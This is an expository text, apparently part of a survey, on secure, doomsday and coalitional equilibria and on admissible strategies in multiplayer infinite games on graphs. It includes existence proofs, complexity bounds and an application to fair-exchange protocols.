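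Their own paper contains a counterexample, which they use for a different purpose. At s1, player 1 moves the token to s2 or s3, and players 2 and 3 never move. Player 1 wants to reach either s2 or s3, player 2 wants to reach s2, and player 3 wants to reach s3. If s2 and s3 are sinks, there are only two strategy profiles:

| Player 1 at s1 | Payoffs | Effect of switching | Secure? | Strongly secure? |
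|---|---|---|---|---|
| to s2 | (1,1,0) | hurts player 2, helps player 3 | yes | no |
| to s3 | (1,0,1) | hurts player 3, helps player 2 | yes | no |

So this game has no strongly secure equilibrium. Chatterjee and colleagues call both profiles secure equilibria, but that is correct only under the preference-based definition, not under the one they state first.

The game is played on the graph also used to show that strongly winning strategies can need memory, where the token returns to s1 after each choice. Player 1 could then visit both s2 and s3 and produce (1,1,1). This outcome is still not strongly secure, because she could stop visiting s3 without lowering her own payoff, which would hurt player 3 and help nobody.

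De Pril and colleagues give a version with payoffs (1,2,0) and (1,0,2), citing De Pril's 2013 doctoral thesis. They regard the failure as a serious drawback of strong security and keep the name "secure equilibrium" for the weaker notion. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues had already used the name this way in *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012), and Mizuno and colleagues still do. Brice's similarly named "strong secure equilibrium" is a different notion, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members.

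### Why strong security can fail

A player who hurts somebody whenever doing so doesn't lower their own payoff can have circular preferences. For example, player 1 would leave (1,1,0) for (1,0,1) to hurt player 2, and then go back to hurt player 3. Le Roux (2013) recalls in *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium* that if we fix the players, the outcomes and each player's preferences, then every finite turn-based game built from them has a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player's preferences contain a cycle.

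Each player's preferences in secure equilibrium have no cycles. Whenever a player moves to a payoff profile she prefers, either her own payoff rises, or it stays the same and the sum of the others' payoffs falls. A series of such moves can therefore never return her to the profile she started from.

Le Roux extends the existence result to infinite games with Borel winning conditions, provided no player has an endless sequence of outcomes in which she prefers each outcome to the one before. With n players and Boolean payoffs, there are only 2^n payoff profiles, so an endless sequence would have to contain a cycle. Le Roux's theorem therefore implies that secure equilibria exist for any number of players with Boolean Borel objectives.

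Endless sequences of improvements do occur when players care about speed. Brihaye and colleagues studied games in which each player wants to reach her target as soon as possible. In these games, a player can keep her own arrival time fixed while another player's gets later and later, and each delay is an improvement for her. They described the existence of secure equilibria with more than two players as an open problem. De Pril and colleagues settled this case with a theorem for continuous payoffs, which also allows chance moves. They also proved a separate theorem for payoffs with finitely many values, with a proof that is more concrete than the argument from acyclic preferences.

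### The existence theorem

De Pril and colleagues prove that every turn-based game without chance moves has a secure equilibrium if each player's payoff takes only finitely many values and is Borel measurable, which here means that the plays giving the player any particular value form a Borel set. The theorem covers all Boolean Borel objectives, and the arena may be infinite.

Without the restriction to finitely many values, even Nash equilibria can fail to exist. Suppose a single player can stop on any day n and receive 1 − 1/n, or never stop and receive 0. Whichever day she chooses, she would receive more by stopping a day later.

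The proof replaces the players' payoffs with new ones that include a small penalty for other players' success. With n players and Boolean payoffs, the new payoffs are:

new payoff = own payoff − (1/(2n)) × (number of other players who win)

The penalty is small enough that a player always prefers winning to losing, whatever happens to the other players. When she goes from losing to winning, her original payoff rises by 1. At worst, all n − 1 other players also go from losing to winning, and her penalty grows by (n − 1)/(2n), which is less than 1/2. Her new payoff therefore rises by more than 1/2.

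For three players, the multiple is 1/6, and the new payoffs depend only on how many players win:

| Number of winners | Example | New payoff of each winner | New payoff of each loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | – | 0 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 1 | −1/6 |
| 2 | (1,1,0) | 5/6 | −1/3 |
| 3 | (1,1,1) | 2/3 | – |

Any winner gets at least 2/3 and any loser at most 0. In the counterexample above, (1,1,0) becomes (5/6, 5/6, −1/3) and (1,0,1) becomes (5/6, −1/3, 5/6). Player 1 gets 5/6 either way, so both choices are Nash equilibria of the new game.

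The recoding used earlier for two players, 2v1 − v2, uses the same idea, with the multiple 1/2 and all payoffs doubled. For payoffs other than 0 and 1, let d be the smallest difference between two distinct payoff values and R the largest absolute value of any payoff. De Pril and colleagues use the multiple d/(2nR). A player who gains must gain at least d. The sum of the others' payoffs can rise by at most (n − 1) × 2R, so the penalty grows by at most d(n − 1)/n, which is less than d.

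### A Nash equilibrium of the new game

The new payoffs are still Borel measurable and take finitely many values, so the earlier argument from determinacy and punishment works if we ask how high a payoff a player can force, rather than whether she can force a win. De Pril and colleagues only sketch this step, because similar constructions are well known.

A player's guarantee after a history is the largest new payoff she can force from there. She cannot force the next higher value, so by Martin's theorem the other players can keep her new payoff from exceeding her guarantee.

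Each player follows a strategy that secures her current guarantee, and switches to a better one whenever her guarantee rises, which can happen only finitely often. Her payoff from the resulting play is at least her guarantee at every point along it. If she deviates, the others prevent her from getting more than her guarantee at the vertex she moves to. This is no higher than her guarantee just before the move, because moving there was one of her options. So no deviation raises her new payoff.

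### Back to the original game

Every Nash equilibrium of the new game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If a player could raise her original payoff by deviating, she would also raise her new payoff, because the gain outweighs the penalty, and this would contradict the equilibrium in the new game.

A free deviation leaves the deviator's original payoff the same and does not raise her new payoff, so it cannot reduce her penalty. The sum of the other players' payoffs therefore does not fall, so the profile is sum-secure and hence secure.

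With Boolean payoffs, the sum-secure equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the new game, because a deviation that turns a win into a loss always lowers the new payoff, and in a sum-secure equilibrium a free deviation never raises it. This method can therefore miss secure equilibria when there are four or more players. In the four-player game above, player 1's new payoff is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4 for (1,1,1,0) and 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 for (1,0,0,1). Only (1,0,0,1) is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, although both are secure in the original.

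Finite memory is enough if the objectives are omega-regular. The set of plays that give a player at least a certain new payoff is then a Boolean combination of the original objectives, so it is also omega-regular. Players can win or prevent such an objective with finite memory, and the theorem of Le Roux and Pauly combines these strategies into a finite-memory Nash equilibrium of the new game.

### How much protection is left?

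A secure equilibrium is a weaker contract with three players than with two, because it allows player 1 to hurt player 2 without lowering their own payoff, as long as player 3 benefits. Under the definition of Brihaye and colleagues, a selfish deviation can therefore leave a single player worse off. They repeat the two-player description, that such a deviation cannot put the other players at a disadvantage, but with more players this is true only of the others as a group.

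Even a player who never moves can change which profiles are secure. Suppose we add a third player to the two-step game who owns no vertices and wins exactly when player 1 loses. If player 1 moves to s1 and player 2 moves to s4, the payoffs are (1,1,0). This profile was not secure in the two-player game. Player 2 can still make player 1 lose by moving to s3, but the payoffs would then be (0,1,1), and the profile is now secure because player 3 gains.

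This seems a serious weakness for verification. A component is no safer when somebody would profit from its failure, and in security applications an attack usually benefits somebody. Strong security, when available, is the better guarantee in such cases.

A game from Mizuno and colleagues shows that it sometimes is. Players 1, 2 and 3 own the vertices a, b and c respectively, and each can move the token from their own vertex to either of the other two or to a sink next to it. Player 1 wants the token to visit c infinitely often, player 2 wants it to visit a, and player 3 wants it to visit b. Only player 3 wins at the sink next to a, only player 1 at the sink next to b, and only player 2 at the sink next to c.

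If the token keeps going from a to b to c and back to a, everybody wins. Player 1 could try to shuttle it between a and c instead, so that she and player 2 still win but player 3 loses. To prevent this, player 3 sends the token to the sink next to c whenever it arrives at c directly from a. Player 3 still loses, but now player 1 does too. In the same way, player 1 punishes player 2 for moving from b back to a, and player 2 punishes player 3 for moving from c back to b. A player who moves directly to a sink also loses.

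Mizuno and colleagues present this profile as a secure equilibrium, but it is also strongly secure, because any player who deviates from the cycle loses instead of winning.

### There may be no best secure equilibrium

With two players, every vertex has a secure payoff profile that is at least as good for both players as any other. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that this fails in their three-player reachability game. Both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) are secure payoff profiles in this game, but player 2 wins only in the first and player 3 only in the second, so neither is best for everybody.

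The existence theorem therefore doesn't determine who wins. In this game, the result depends on which sink player 1 chooses, and neither her own objective nor her wish to hurt the others gives her a reason to prefer one.

Unequal penalties can break the tie. For Boolean payoffs, the existence proof still works if each player subtracts a different positive amount for each opponent who wins, as long as these amounts add up to less than 1. If player 1 subtracts more for player 2's success than for player 3's, she will choose (1,0,1). But then the choice of penalties decides who wins, and the graph and objectives don't determine what the penalties should be.

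A designer usually cares about particular components, and can instead ask whether some secure equilibrium lets all of them win. This is the constrained existence problem. However, a positive answer is less useful than it is with two players. In the three-player game, player 2 wins in one secure equilibrium, but player 1 can abandon it at any time without losing anything.

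## Which players can win in a secure equilibrium, and how hard is it to decide?

In the three-player game with the cycle a, b, c, everybody wins in one secure equilibrium. In another, player 1 moves from a to b, and player 2 moves from b to the sink next to it, where only player 1 wins. If player 2 moves to a or c instead, the token ends up back at a, and player 1 sends it to the sink next to a, where only player 3 wins. Player 2 therefore loses whatever she does. Her deviation would make player 1 lose but player 3 win, so the profile is still secure.

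A designer who needs all three components to work has to ask for the first of these equilibria. Mizuno and colleagues studied this constrained existence problem, which is to decide, given a game, a starting vertex and a payoff profile v, whether there is a secure equilibrium from that vertex with exactly the payoffs v. Below, W is the set of players who win in v, and L is the set of players who lose.

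### What the other players must be able to prevent

A path with payoffs v can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if the other players can still make each loser lose wherever she leaves the path. In a secure equilibrium, they must also deter the winners from deviating, because a winner may deviate just to lower another player's payoff.

Let φ_i be player i's objective and ¬φ_i its complement. Let φ_W be the set of plays in which every player in W wins, and φ_L the set of plays in which at least one player in L wins.

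| Player | Outcomes she prefers to v | What the others must be able to force |
|---|---|---|
| w in W | w wins, somebody else in W loses, nobody in L wins | φ_W ∪ φ_L ∪ ¬φ_w |
| l in L | l wins; or somebody in W loses and nobody in L wins | (φ_W ∪ φ_L) ∩ ¬φ_l |

Each term in the first formula gives one reason why w would not want the outcome. If φ_W holds, she has hurt nobody. If φ_L holds, somebody who was going to lose now wins, which she does not count as an improvement. If ¬φ_w holds, her deviation has made her lose. The second formula requires ¬φ_l because l prefers any outcome in which she wins. The others must also make sure that everybody in W still wins or that another player in L wins, because a player who loses anyway gives up nothing by hurting the winners.

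Let A_v be the set of vertices from which the others can do this for every player. With ⟨⟨P⟩⟩(φ) for the winning region of coalition P with objective φ, and I for the set of all players, this is

A_v = ⋂_{w∈W} ⟨⟨I∖{w}⟩⟩(φ_W ∪ φ_L ∪ ¬φ_w) ∩ ⋂_{l∈L} ⟨⟨I∖{l}⟩⟩((φ_W ∪ φ_L) ∩ ¬φ_l).

Mizuno and colleagues prove that a secure equilibrium with payoffs v exists from a vertex exactly when some infinite path from that vertex stays inside A_v and has payoffs v.

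If there is such a path, the usual punishment argument applies. The players follow the path, and if one of them leaves it, the others restrain her. Conversely, suppose the play of some profile has payoffs v but visits a vertex outside A_v. By determinacy, some player can force an outcome she prefers from that vertex. She can follow the profile until the token gets there and then switch to a strategy that forces that outcome, so the profile is not a secure equilibrium.

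Like the four-region procedure for two players, this method needs prefix-independent objectives. Mizuno and colleagues do not state this assumption, but all the objectives they analyse satisfy it.

For two players, the formulas reproduce the earlier theory. If v is (1,1), the condition for restraining player 1 becomes "player 1 loses or player 2 wins", which is what a retaliating strategy of player 2 guarantees. If v is (1,0), player 1 does not have to be restrained, and the condition for restraining player 2 becomes "player 1 wins and player 2 loses", so player 1 needs a strongly winning strategy.

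With more players, the term φ_L distinguishes secure from strongly secure equilibria. Deleting it from both formulas gives a test for strongly secure equilibria, and the same proof shows that the test is correct.

### The three-player cycle

In the cyclic game, all objectives are Büchi. Let a′, b′ and c′ be the sinks next to a, b and c, respectively. (In the paper, the six vertices are s0 to s5.) Player 1 wants the token to visit c or b′ infinitely often, player 2 wants a or c′, and player 3 wants b or a′.

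Suppose the designer demands (1,1,1). The set L is then empty. To restrain player 1, players 2 and 3 must ensure that everybody wins or that player 1 loses. They can do this from every vertex except b′, where player 1 has already won alone. From b, for example, player 2 can move to c and player 3 can then move to c′. Similarly, the others can restrain player 2 everywhere except at c′, and player 3 everywhere except at a′. So A_v consists of a, b and c. The cycle stays inside this set and everybody wins on it, so the answer is yes from each of these vertices.

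Suppose the designer wants the payoffs (1,1,0). The token would have to move back and forth between a and c forever, because player 3 wins if the token visits b infinitely often. Players 1 and 2 can make player 3 lose, so a Nash equilibrium can have this outcome. But player 3 owns c and can move from there to c′, where player 1 loses, player 2 still wins and player 3 is no worse off. Players 1 and 2 can't prevent this, so c is outside A_v and no secure equilibrium has these payoffs.

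By symmetry, no secure equilibrium has exactly two winners. Every play in this game has a winner, so the players cannot all lose. The possible secure payoff profiles from the cycle are therefore (1,1,1) and the three profiles with a single winner.

### How hard is the problem?

Mizuno and colleagues give these bounds. "P-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in P.

| | Büchi | Co-Büchi | Parity | Muller |
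|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | co-NP | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Lower bound | P-hard | P-hard | NP-hard and co-NP-hard | as for parity |

The second step, finding a path, is easy for Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives, so the hard part is computing A_v. If the players have Büchi objectives, each coalition has a Streett objective. A Streett objective lists pairs of vertex sets and requires, for every pair, that a play visiting the first set infinitely often also visits the second infinitely often. Zero-sum Streett games are in co-NP. If the players have co-Büchi objectives, the coalitions have Rabin objectives instead, and Rabin games are in NP.

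We can close the gap between these two upper bounds and P because the coalitions' objectives are much simpler than general Streett and Rabin objectives. If the objectives are Büchi and w is a player in W, the other players must ensure either that the token visits w's targets only finitely often or that, for each player i in W, it infinitely often visits a target of i or of somebody in L. A counter can check the second condition. It goes through the players in W in order, moves past player i when the token visits a target of i or of somebody in L, and starts again after the last player. The condition holds exactly when the counter completes infinitely many rounds.

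Recording the counter in the vertices multiplies the size of the arena by at most the number of players. The objective then becomes a parity objective with three priorities: 0 when the counter completes a round, 1 at w's other targets, and 2 everywhere else. Parity games with a fixed number of priorities are solvable in polynomial time. The same counter works for players in L. For co-Büchi objectives, we can use the counter to compute where the deviator can force an outcome she prefers, and then take the complement. Together with the lower bound, this makes both problems P-complete.

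For parity objectives, the lower bounds already hold with two players. It is co-NP-hard to decide whether a player can force two parity objectives at once in a zero-sum game. To reduce this problem to secure equilibria, player 1 gets the first objective and player 2 gets the complement of the second, which is also a parity objective. A secure equilibrium with payoffs (1,0) then exists exactly when player 1 can force both original objectives. NP-hardness comes from the profile (1,1), where each player needs to force one of two parity objectives.

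With two players, these bounds are exact. The problem is in co-NP for (1,0), since the objective to be forced is a Streett objective, and in NP for (1,1), since both are Rabin objectives. With three or more players, a gap remains between the lower bounds and PSPACE.

If a designer leaves the results of k players open, there are 2^k payoff profiles to try. The problem stays in PSPACE, because an algorithm can try them one at a time and reuse the same memory. For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, the problem is in NP, because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the missing results and check them in polynomial time. Leaving results open may make the problem harder. For Nash equilibria with co-Büchi objectives, the problem is NP-complete when the designer names only players who must win, but can be solved in polynomial time when she specifies every result.

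### Doomsday equilibria

The constrained problem assumes that only one player deviates and all the others unite against her. Chatterjee and colleagues instead study doomsday equilibria, in which each player must be able to protect herself against all the others. A doomsday equilibrium is a profile in which everybody wins and each player's strategy guarantees that, if she loses, everybody loses.

With two players, the condition is that both win and both strategies are retaliating, so doomsday equilibria are exactly the secure equilibria in which both win.

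With three players, the doomsday condition is stricter. The cyclic game has no doomsday equilibrium, because every play has a winner and no player can force a win alone from a, b or c. For example, when player 3 punishes player 1 by moving to c′, player 2 still wins.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which the threat does work. Three players take turns, and each can either pass or share information that the other two need. Each wants to receive information infinitely often. In one doomsday equilibrium, everyone shares on every turn, and if anyone fails to, all stop sharing for good. In another, player 1 never shares, while players 2 and 3 do. All three still win, because each receives information from player 2 or player 3. A doomsday equilibrium protects a player's objective but doesn't ensure the work is divided fairly.

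For prefix-independent objectives, the algorithm first computes a retaliation region for each player, the set of vertices from which she can ensure that she wins or everybody loses. It then looks for a path on which everybody wins and which stays in all these regions. The complexity depends heavily on the objectives:

- For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, the problem is P-complete.
- For reachability objectives, which need a slightly different algorithm, it is also P-complete. Once the token reaches one player's target, she has won and doomsday is no longer possible, so from there every player must be able to force her own win.
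- For safety objectives, it is PSPACE-complete. A player who retaliates has to make every other player lose, so she may have to steer the token to several unsafe sets, in an order that depends on what the others do.
- For parity objectives, it is in PSPACE and both NP-hard and co-NP-hard.

### Coalitions and fair exchange

Ruining everybody is an extreme response to an attack, and harming at least one attacker may be enough. Brice calls a coalition's deviation harmful if it lowers the payoff of somebody outside the coalition without lowering the payoff of anybody inside it. A coalitional strong secure equilibrium is a profile with no harmful deviation.

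The cycle in the three-player game is such an equilibrium. For example, players 1 and 2 can't make player 3 lose while both still win. They would have to keep moving the token between a and c, but player 3 would send it to c′, where player 1 loses. Every doomsday equilibrium also qualifies, because an attack that makes an outsider lose makes the attackers lose too.

The definition forbids only harmful deviations, so a coalitional strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. One example is the profile in the two-step game where player 1 moves to s2 and player 2 plans to move to s4. If every player wins, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, since nobody has anything to gain by deviating.

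With two players, a coalitional equilibrium always exists, because only single-player coalitions leave an outsider to harm, so every secure equilibrium is also coalitional. With three players, one may not exist. For example, the game where player 1 chooses between payoffs (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) has no strongly secure equilibrium, and so no coalitional one, because a single player counts as a coalition.

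Brice and colleagues developed the notion for exchange protocols. For example, Alice and Bob might agree to swap two digital items. An agent is wronged if she sends her item and never receives the other. Her payoff is then 0, and otherwise it is 1. A protocol may leave some details open, such as when to send a message, so Brice and colleagues represent it as a set of strategy profiles. A protocol is safe if no group of agents can wrong an outsider without wronging one of its own members. They prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every profile in the set is a coalitional strong secure equilibrium in which every agent has payoff 1.

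With only Alice and Bob, no safe protocol completes the exchange, because one of them can always keep their own item and still receive the other's. A protocol in which neither sends anything is safe but useless. The designer therefore needs a correctness condition, here that the exchange takes place, as well as a payoff profile. The designer should not model this condition as the objective of an extra player, because a deviation that only stopped the exchange would then count as harming that player.

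A trusted third party solves the problem. An agent who has sent an item and received nothing can alert the third party, which forces the other agent to send theirs. In the model, the third party is wronged whenever Alice or Bob is, so it never has a reason to join an attack on either.

The third party rarely has to act. In one version of the protocol, Alice sends her item between times 1 and 7, Bob sends his between times 3 and 12, and each delivery takes at most 6 time units. Both items therefore arrive by time 18, and neither agent calls the third party before time 23. If a delivery is slower than planned, an agent may call the third party unnecessarily, but the exchange is still safe.

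The communication network is also a player, and it may help anybody by delaying messages. It must deliver every message eventually, but a finite graph that allows arbitrarily long delays also contains a path on which a message never arrives. Brice and colleagues set the payoffs so that the network loses on such a path and everybody else wins. The path therefore can't count as an attack on Alice or Bob.

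The same framework covers completely hostile and completely trusted agents. Brice models a completely hostile agent as a player who always wins, since she can join any attack without being harmed, and a completely trusted agent as a player who loses whenever anyone else does.

When exchanges repeat, three agents can sometimes swap items without a trusted third party. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have endless items to swap with the other two, and each acts as intermediary when the other two swap. Charlie could help Alice cheat Bob, but Bob would then stop dealing with both of them. Alice would still have gained an item, but Charlie would have lost a trading partner and gained nothing.

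This argument holds only if Bob has one swap in progress at a time. If he has sent items to both Alice and Charlie, they can help each other cheat him, and both gain. The argument also fails if Alice can pay Charlie outside the protocol and the model doesn't include such payments.

### Finding and checking a safe protocol

Brice uses a two-player zero-sum game called the deviator game to decide whether there is a coalitional strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs and a given correctness condition. At each vertex, Prover proposes an edge, and Challenger either accepts it or chooses another. If Challenger chooses another, the owner of the vertex joins a list of deviators. If the list stays empty, Prover wins if the play has the given payoffs and meets the correctness condition. If the list is not empty, Challenger wins if the play is a harmful deviation, meaning that nobody on the list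 gets less than their given payoff and somebody not on the list does. The equilibrium exists exactly when Prover has a winning strategy.

With n players, there are 2^n possible lists, so the deviator game can be exponentially larger than the original. But names are never removed from the list, so it can change at most n times. A recursive algorithm can therefore solve the game one list at a time, calling itself whenever a name is added, and use only polynomial memory. With parity objectives, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

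The problem remains PSPACE-hard with co-Büchi objectives, even without a correctness condition. The hardness comes from the choice of coalition. In the proof, each variable of a logical formula has one player for "true" and one for "false", and the players who join the attack encode an assignment of truth values. Doomsday equilibria also guard against coalitions, but with co-Büchi objectives they are easier to find because a player's threat is the same whoever attacks her.

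The problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, if a separate parity automaton defines each player's objective. The algorithm has to track all the automata at once, and the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of players. If the number of players and the number of priorities are both fixed, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

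Checking an existing protocol can be easier. Brice and colleagues look for a path that follows the protocol and another that departs from it, where the second makes some agent worse off but none of the deviators. With parity objectives, the check is co-NP-complete if a single finite-state machine describes the protocol, and PSPACE-complete if each agent has a separate machine. For a fixed number of agents, both versions take polynomial time.

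## When is a strategy admissible, and do admissible strategies always exist?

Every equilibrium described so far is a property of a whole strategy profile, because whether a player wants to deviate depends on what all the others do. Berwanger (2007), in *Admissibility in Infinite Games*, objected that players are not told each other's strategies, and that programs have no steady state from which to learn them. His alternative was admissibility, a property of individual strategies that comes from classical game theory.

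### Dominance

Fix a starting vertex. A strategy σ′ of a player dominates her strategy σ if

- σ′ wins against every combination of the other players' strategies against which σ wins, and
- σ′ also wins against some combination against which σ loses.

Game theorists call this weak dominance because σ′ needs to do better in only one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy of the same player dominates it, and an admissible profile consists of admissible strategies.

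Admissibility is a condition on each strategy separately. Nothing requires the strategies in an admissible profile to fit together, so the profile need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses a or b, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 wins. Player 2 herself wins whatever happens, so all four of her strategies are admissible:

| Player 2 lets player 1 win | Player 1 chooses a | Player 1 chooses b |
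|---|---|---|
| only after a | wins | loses |
| only after b | loses | wins |
| after both | wins | wins |
| after neither | loses | loses |

The first two rows show that neither of player 1's choices dominates the other, so all eight profiles are admissible. In two of them, player 1 picks the branch where she loses although she would have won on the other, so these two are not Nash equilibria. She could not have foreseen her mistake, because she chooses before she learns what player 2 will do.

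Conversely, a Nash equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy, as in the equilibrium of the stopping game where player 2 threatens to stop at v2.

In the two-step game, player 1 wins only if the token reaches s4. She loses if she moves to s2, whatever player 2 does, but wins if she moves to s1 and player 2 continues to s4, so moving to s1 dominates moving to s2. Player 2 wins at both s3 and s4, so her two strategies do equally well against either move by player 1, and both are admissible. This leaves two admissible profiles, with payoffs (0,1) and (1,1).

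The only secure equilibrium of this game is not among them, because player 1 moves to s2 in it. Dominance compares only a player's own results, so it does not matter that player 2 also loses at s2.

### The value of a history

Applying the definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many strategies in infinitely many cases. It is easier to look at what a player can still achieve at each point of the play. The value of a history for a player is

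- 1 if she can force a win from there,
- 0 if she can't force a win but can still win with the others' help, and
- −1 if she can no longer win, whatever anybody does.

The past counts. With a safety objective, for example, every history that has visited an unsafe vertex has value −1.

If a player's value is 1 at the start, her admissible strategies are exactly her winning strategies. A winning strategy wins whatever the other players do, so no strategy dominates it, and it dominates every strategy that sometimes loses. If her value is −1 at the start, all her strategies lose whatever the other players do, so all are admissible.

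That leaves the value 0, where the classical theory of zero-sum games treats all strategies as equally good. Faella (2008) disagreed in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*. The opponent in such a model is often not really an enemy. For instance, when an operating system's scheduler plays against the applications it runs, they may behave randomly or even cooperate. A model may also give the opponent more moves than it has in practice. In either case, a player who keeps trying may win from a position that is lost in theory.

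Faella proved that a strategy is admissible exactly when it meets two conditions at every history that can arise while the player follows it:

1. If the value is 1, the strategy wins from there whatever the others do.
2. If the value is 0, the strategy wins from there against at least one behavior of the others.

According to *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017), the strategy itself has to achieve the value of every history it reaches. Faella considers only two players, but the result holds for any number. Dominance takes every possible behavior of the other players into account, so we can treat them as a single opponent.

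Both conditions are necessary. If a strategy violates the first one at some history, the player can keep it everywhere else and switch to a winning strategy after that history. The new strategy never does worse, and it wins in a case where the old one lost. If a strategy violates the second condition at some history, it always loses after that history, so the player cannot do worse by switching there to a strategy that can win with help.

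The other direction uses an idea that recurs throughout the theory. Suppose σ meets both conditions, and σ′ wins against some strategies of the other players that beat σ. The two plays agree up to a history h, where the player's moves differ. The value of h must be 0, because σ would have won if it were 1, and σ′ would have lost if it were −1.

The other players can play as before until h and then make their behavior depend on her move. If she makes the move σ prescribes, they play so that σ wins, which is possible by the second condition. If she makes the move σ′ prescribes, they play so that σ′ loses, which is possible because she cannot force a win from h and so cannot force one after any move she makes there. Against this behavior σ wins and σ′ loses, so σ′ does not dominate σ.

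Both choices in the first example are admissible because, whichever branch player 1 picks, player 2 might have helped only there.

### A local test

A player's own move can never raise her value, because she could already achieve before the move anything she can achieve after it. Under an admissible strategy, her moves never lower it either. A move from 1 to 0 would violate Faella's first condition, and a move from 0 to −1 would violate the second. Other players' moves can raise or lower a value of 0, but they cannot change a value of 1 or −1. So while she follows an admissible strategy, her value changes at most once, from 0 to 1 or −1, and only through another player's move.

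This suggests a local test of whether each edge a player chooses keeps her value the same. Every admissible strategy passes this test, and Brenguier and colleagues prove that the converse holds for safety objectives.

The proof depends on the fact that a player with a safety objective wins if her value never falls to −1, since visiting an unsafe vertex would bring it there. Suppose her strategy passes the test. If the value is 1, her own moves keep it there and nobody else can lower it, so she wins. If the value is 0, the others can help her by always avoiding edges that lead to −1. They always have another edge, because otherwise the value would already be −1. The strategy therefore wins with their help, and both of Faella's conditions hold.

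In the stopping game, player 1 has a safety objective. Her value is 1 at v1 and 0 at v2, so her admissible strategies are the ones that stop immediately. Player 2 has value 0 at v2, and stopping there would lower it to −1, so she has to return the token every time. This strategy is admissible because player 1 might always stop next. All admissible profiles from v1 therefore end at t1 with payoffs (1,1).

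For safety objectives, the test also describes all admissible strategies. Suppose each vertex of the arena records which players have already visited an unsafe vertex. A player's value then depends only on the current vertex, and we can delete every edge that lowers the value of the player who owns it. The admissible strategies are exactly those that use only the remaining edges. With n players, recording who has lost can make the arena up to 2^n times larger.

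### When the value stays at 0 for ever

With other objectives, a strategy can pass the local test and still have no chance of winning. Suppose that at a vertex u, player 1 can either leave the token at u or move it to x. At x, player 2 moves it either to player 1's target or to a sink where player 1 loses. Staying at u never lowers player 1's value, which is 0 at both u and x. But if she stays forever, she loses whatever player 2's strategy is. Eventually moving to x dominates this, because player 2 might then move the token to the target. Since the target can be a sink, the same game shows that passing the test does not guarantee admissibility for reachability, Büchi and Muller objectives.

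Now suppose that waiting sends the token through a vertex w, where player 2 can either return it to u or send it straight to the target. Waiting for ever is now admissible because, although player 1 may still lose, each wait gives player 2 another opportunity to help. This pair of games simplifies one that Brenguier and colleagues use to explain their condition for Muller objectives.

They call a vertex a "Help!"-state of a player if somebody else owns it and it has at least two outgoing edges after which her value is 0 or 1. On a play that passes through such a vertex, its owner could have moved differently without ruining her chances. The vertex w is a "Help!"-state of player 1, but x isn't, because one of its two edges leads to a sink where she loses. A play is the outcome of some admissible strategy of a player if her own moves never lower her value and the play satisfies the condition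 in the matching row:

| Her value | Condition on the play |
|---|---|
| is 1 from some point on | she wins |
| is −1 from some point on | none |
| stays at 0 for ever | she wins, or the play visits her "Help!"-states infinitely often |

The second row has no further condition because only another player can have caused the fall to −1.

To understand the third row, suppose she loses a play that visits "Help!"-states only finitely often. After the last visit, her value drops to −1 if any other player leaves the play. Her strategy can then no longer win, even with help, although her value along the play is still 0. This violates Faella's second condition. If the play visits "Help!"-states infinitely often, another player can always leave it later and give her a chance to win.

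The player does have to take the help when it comes. The table describes single plays, so every play of a strategy could satisfy the third row even if the strategy passed infinitely many "Help!"-states, ignored the help whenever it came, and never won. Such a strategy is dominated.

A player can also win while the value stays at 0. In one of Faella's games, player 1 wants the token to return to a home vertex infinitely often. Each time it is there, she can either give up or send it to player 2, who may return it. If she always sends it and player 2 always returns it, she wins, even though she can't force a win at any point.

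Faella uses this game to compare admissibility with another reasonable rule, maximising the probability of winning against an opponent who moves at random. A random opponent will almost surely fail to return the token at some point, so trying and giving up both win with probability 0. They are equally good under the probabilistic rule, but only trying is admissible. In another game, player 1 can go straight to her target or take a route on which player 2 could delay her for ever. Both routes succeed with probability 1 against a random opponent, but only the direct one always succeeds, so the other is dominated.

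### Chains of ever better strategies

In a game with finitely many strategies, an admissible strategy always exists. If a strategy is dominated, we can move to one that dominates it, and repeat. We never return to an earlier strategy, so we eventually reach one that nothing dominates. With infinitely many strategies, this process may never end, in which case every strategy we reach is dominated.

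Such chains occur in very small games. In the asking game, player 1 wins if player 2 ever grants a request. Asking k + 1 times and then quitting dominates asking k times and then quitting, because player 2 might grant only request k + 1. This holds for every k, so there is no best time to quit.

The chain is harmless here because asking forever dominates every strategy in it and is admissible. A player who asks forever without getting an answer loses, but a player who quits also loses, so asking forever is never worse than quitting.

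Berwanger proved that when objectives are Boolean, so that there are only two payoffs, every player has an admissible strategy and every dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one. He also proved both results for each round of repeated elimination of dominated strategies. If the objectives are omega-regular, the admissible strategies form a regular set, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise them when we write each strategy as an infinite tree of histories and moves.

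For a single round, we can prove both existence results with Faella's two conditions. The first proof follows a construction that *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) gives for a wider class of games. At a history of value 0, the player picks a winning play that extends the history and follows it. If another player deviates and the value is still 0, she picks a new play. As soon as the value becomes 1, she switches to a winning strategy, and if it becomes −1, she moves arbitrarily.

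This strategy is admissible. At every history of value 0 that it reaches, the other players can make her win by staying on the play she is following. At every history of value 1, she is using a winning strategy.

Any dominated strategy σ reaches some histories that violate one of the two conditions. Consider a new strategy that follows σ until the play first reaches such a history, then switches to the admissible strategy just described. Where σ violates the first condition, the new strategy always wins. Where σ violates the second, σ never wins, so the new strategy cannot do worse, and it can win if the other players help. The new strategy therefore dominates σ.

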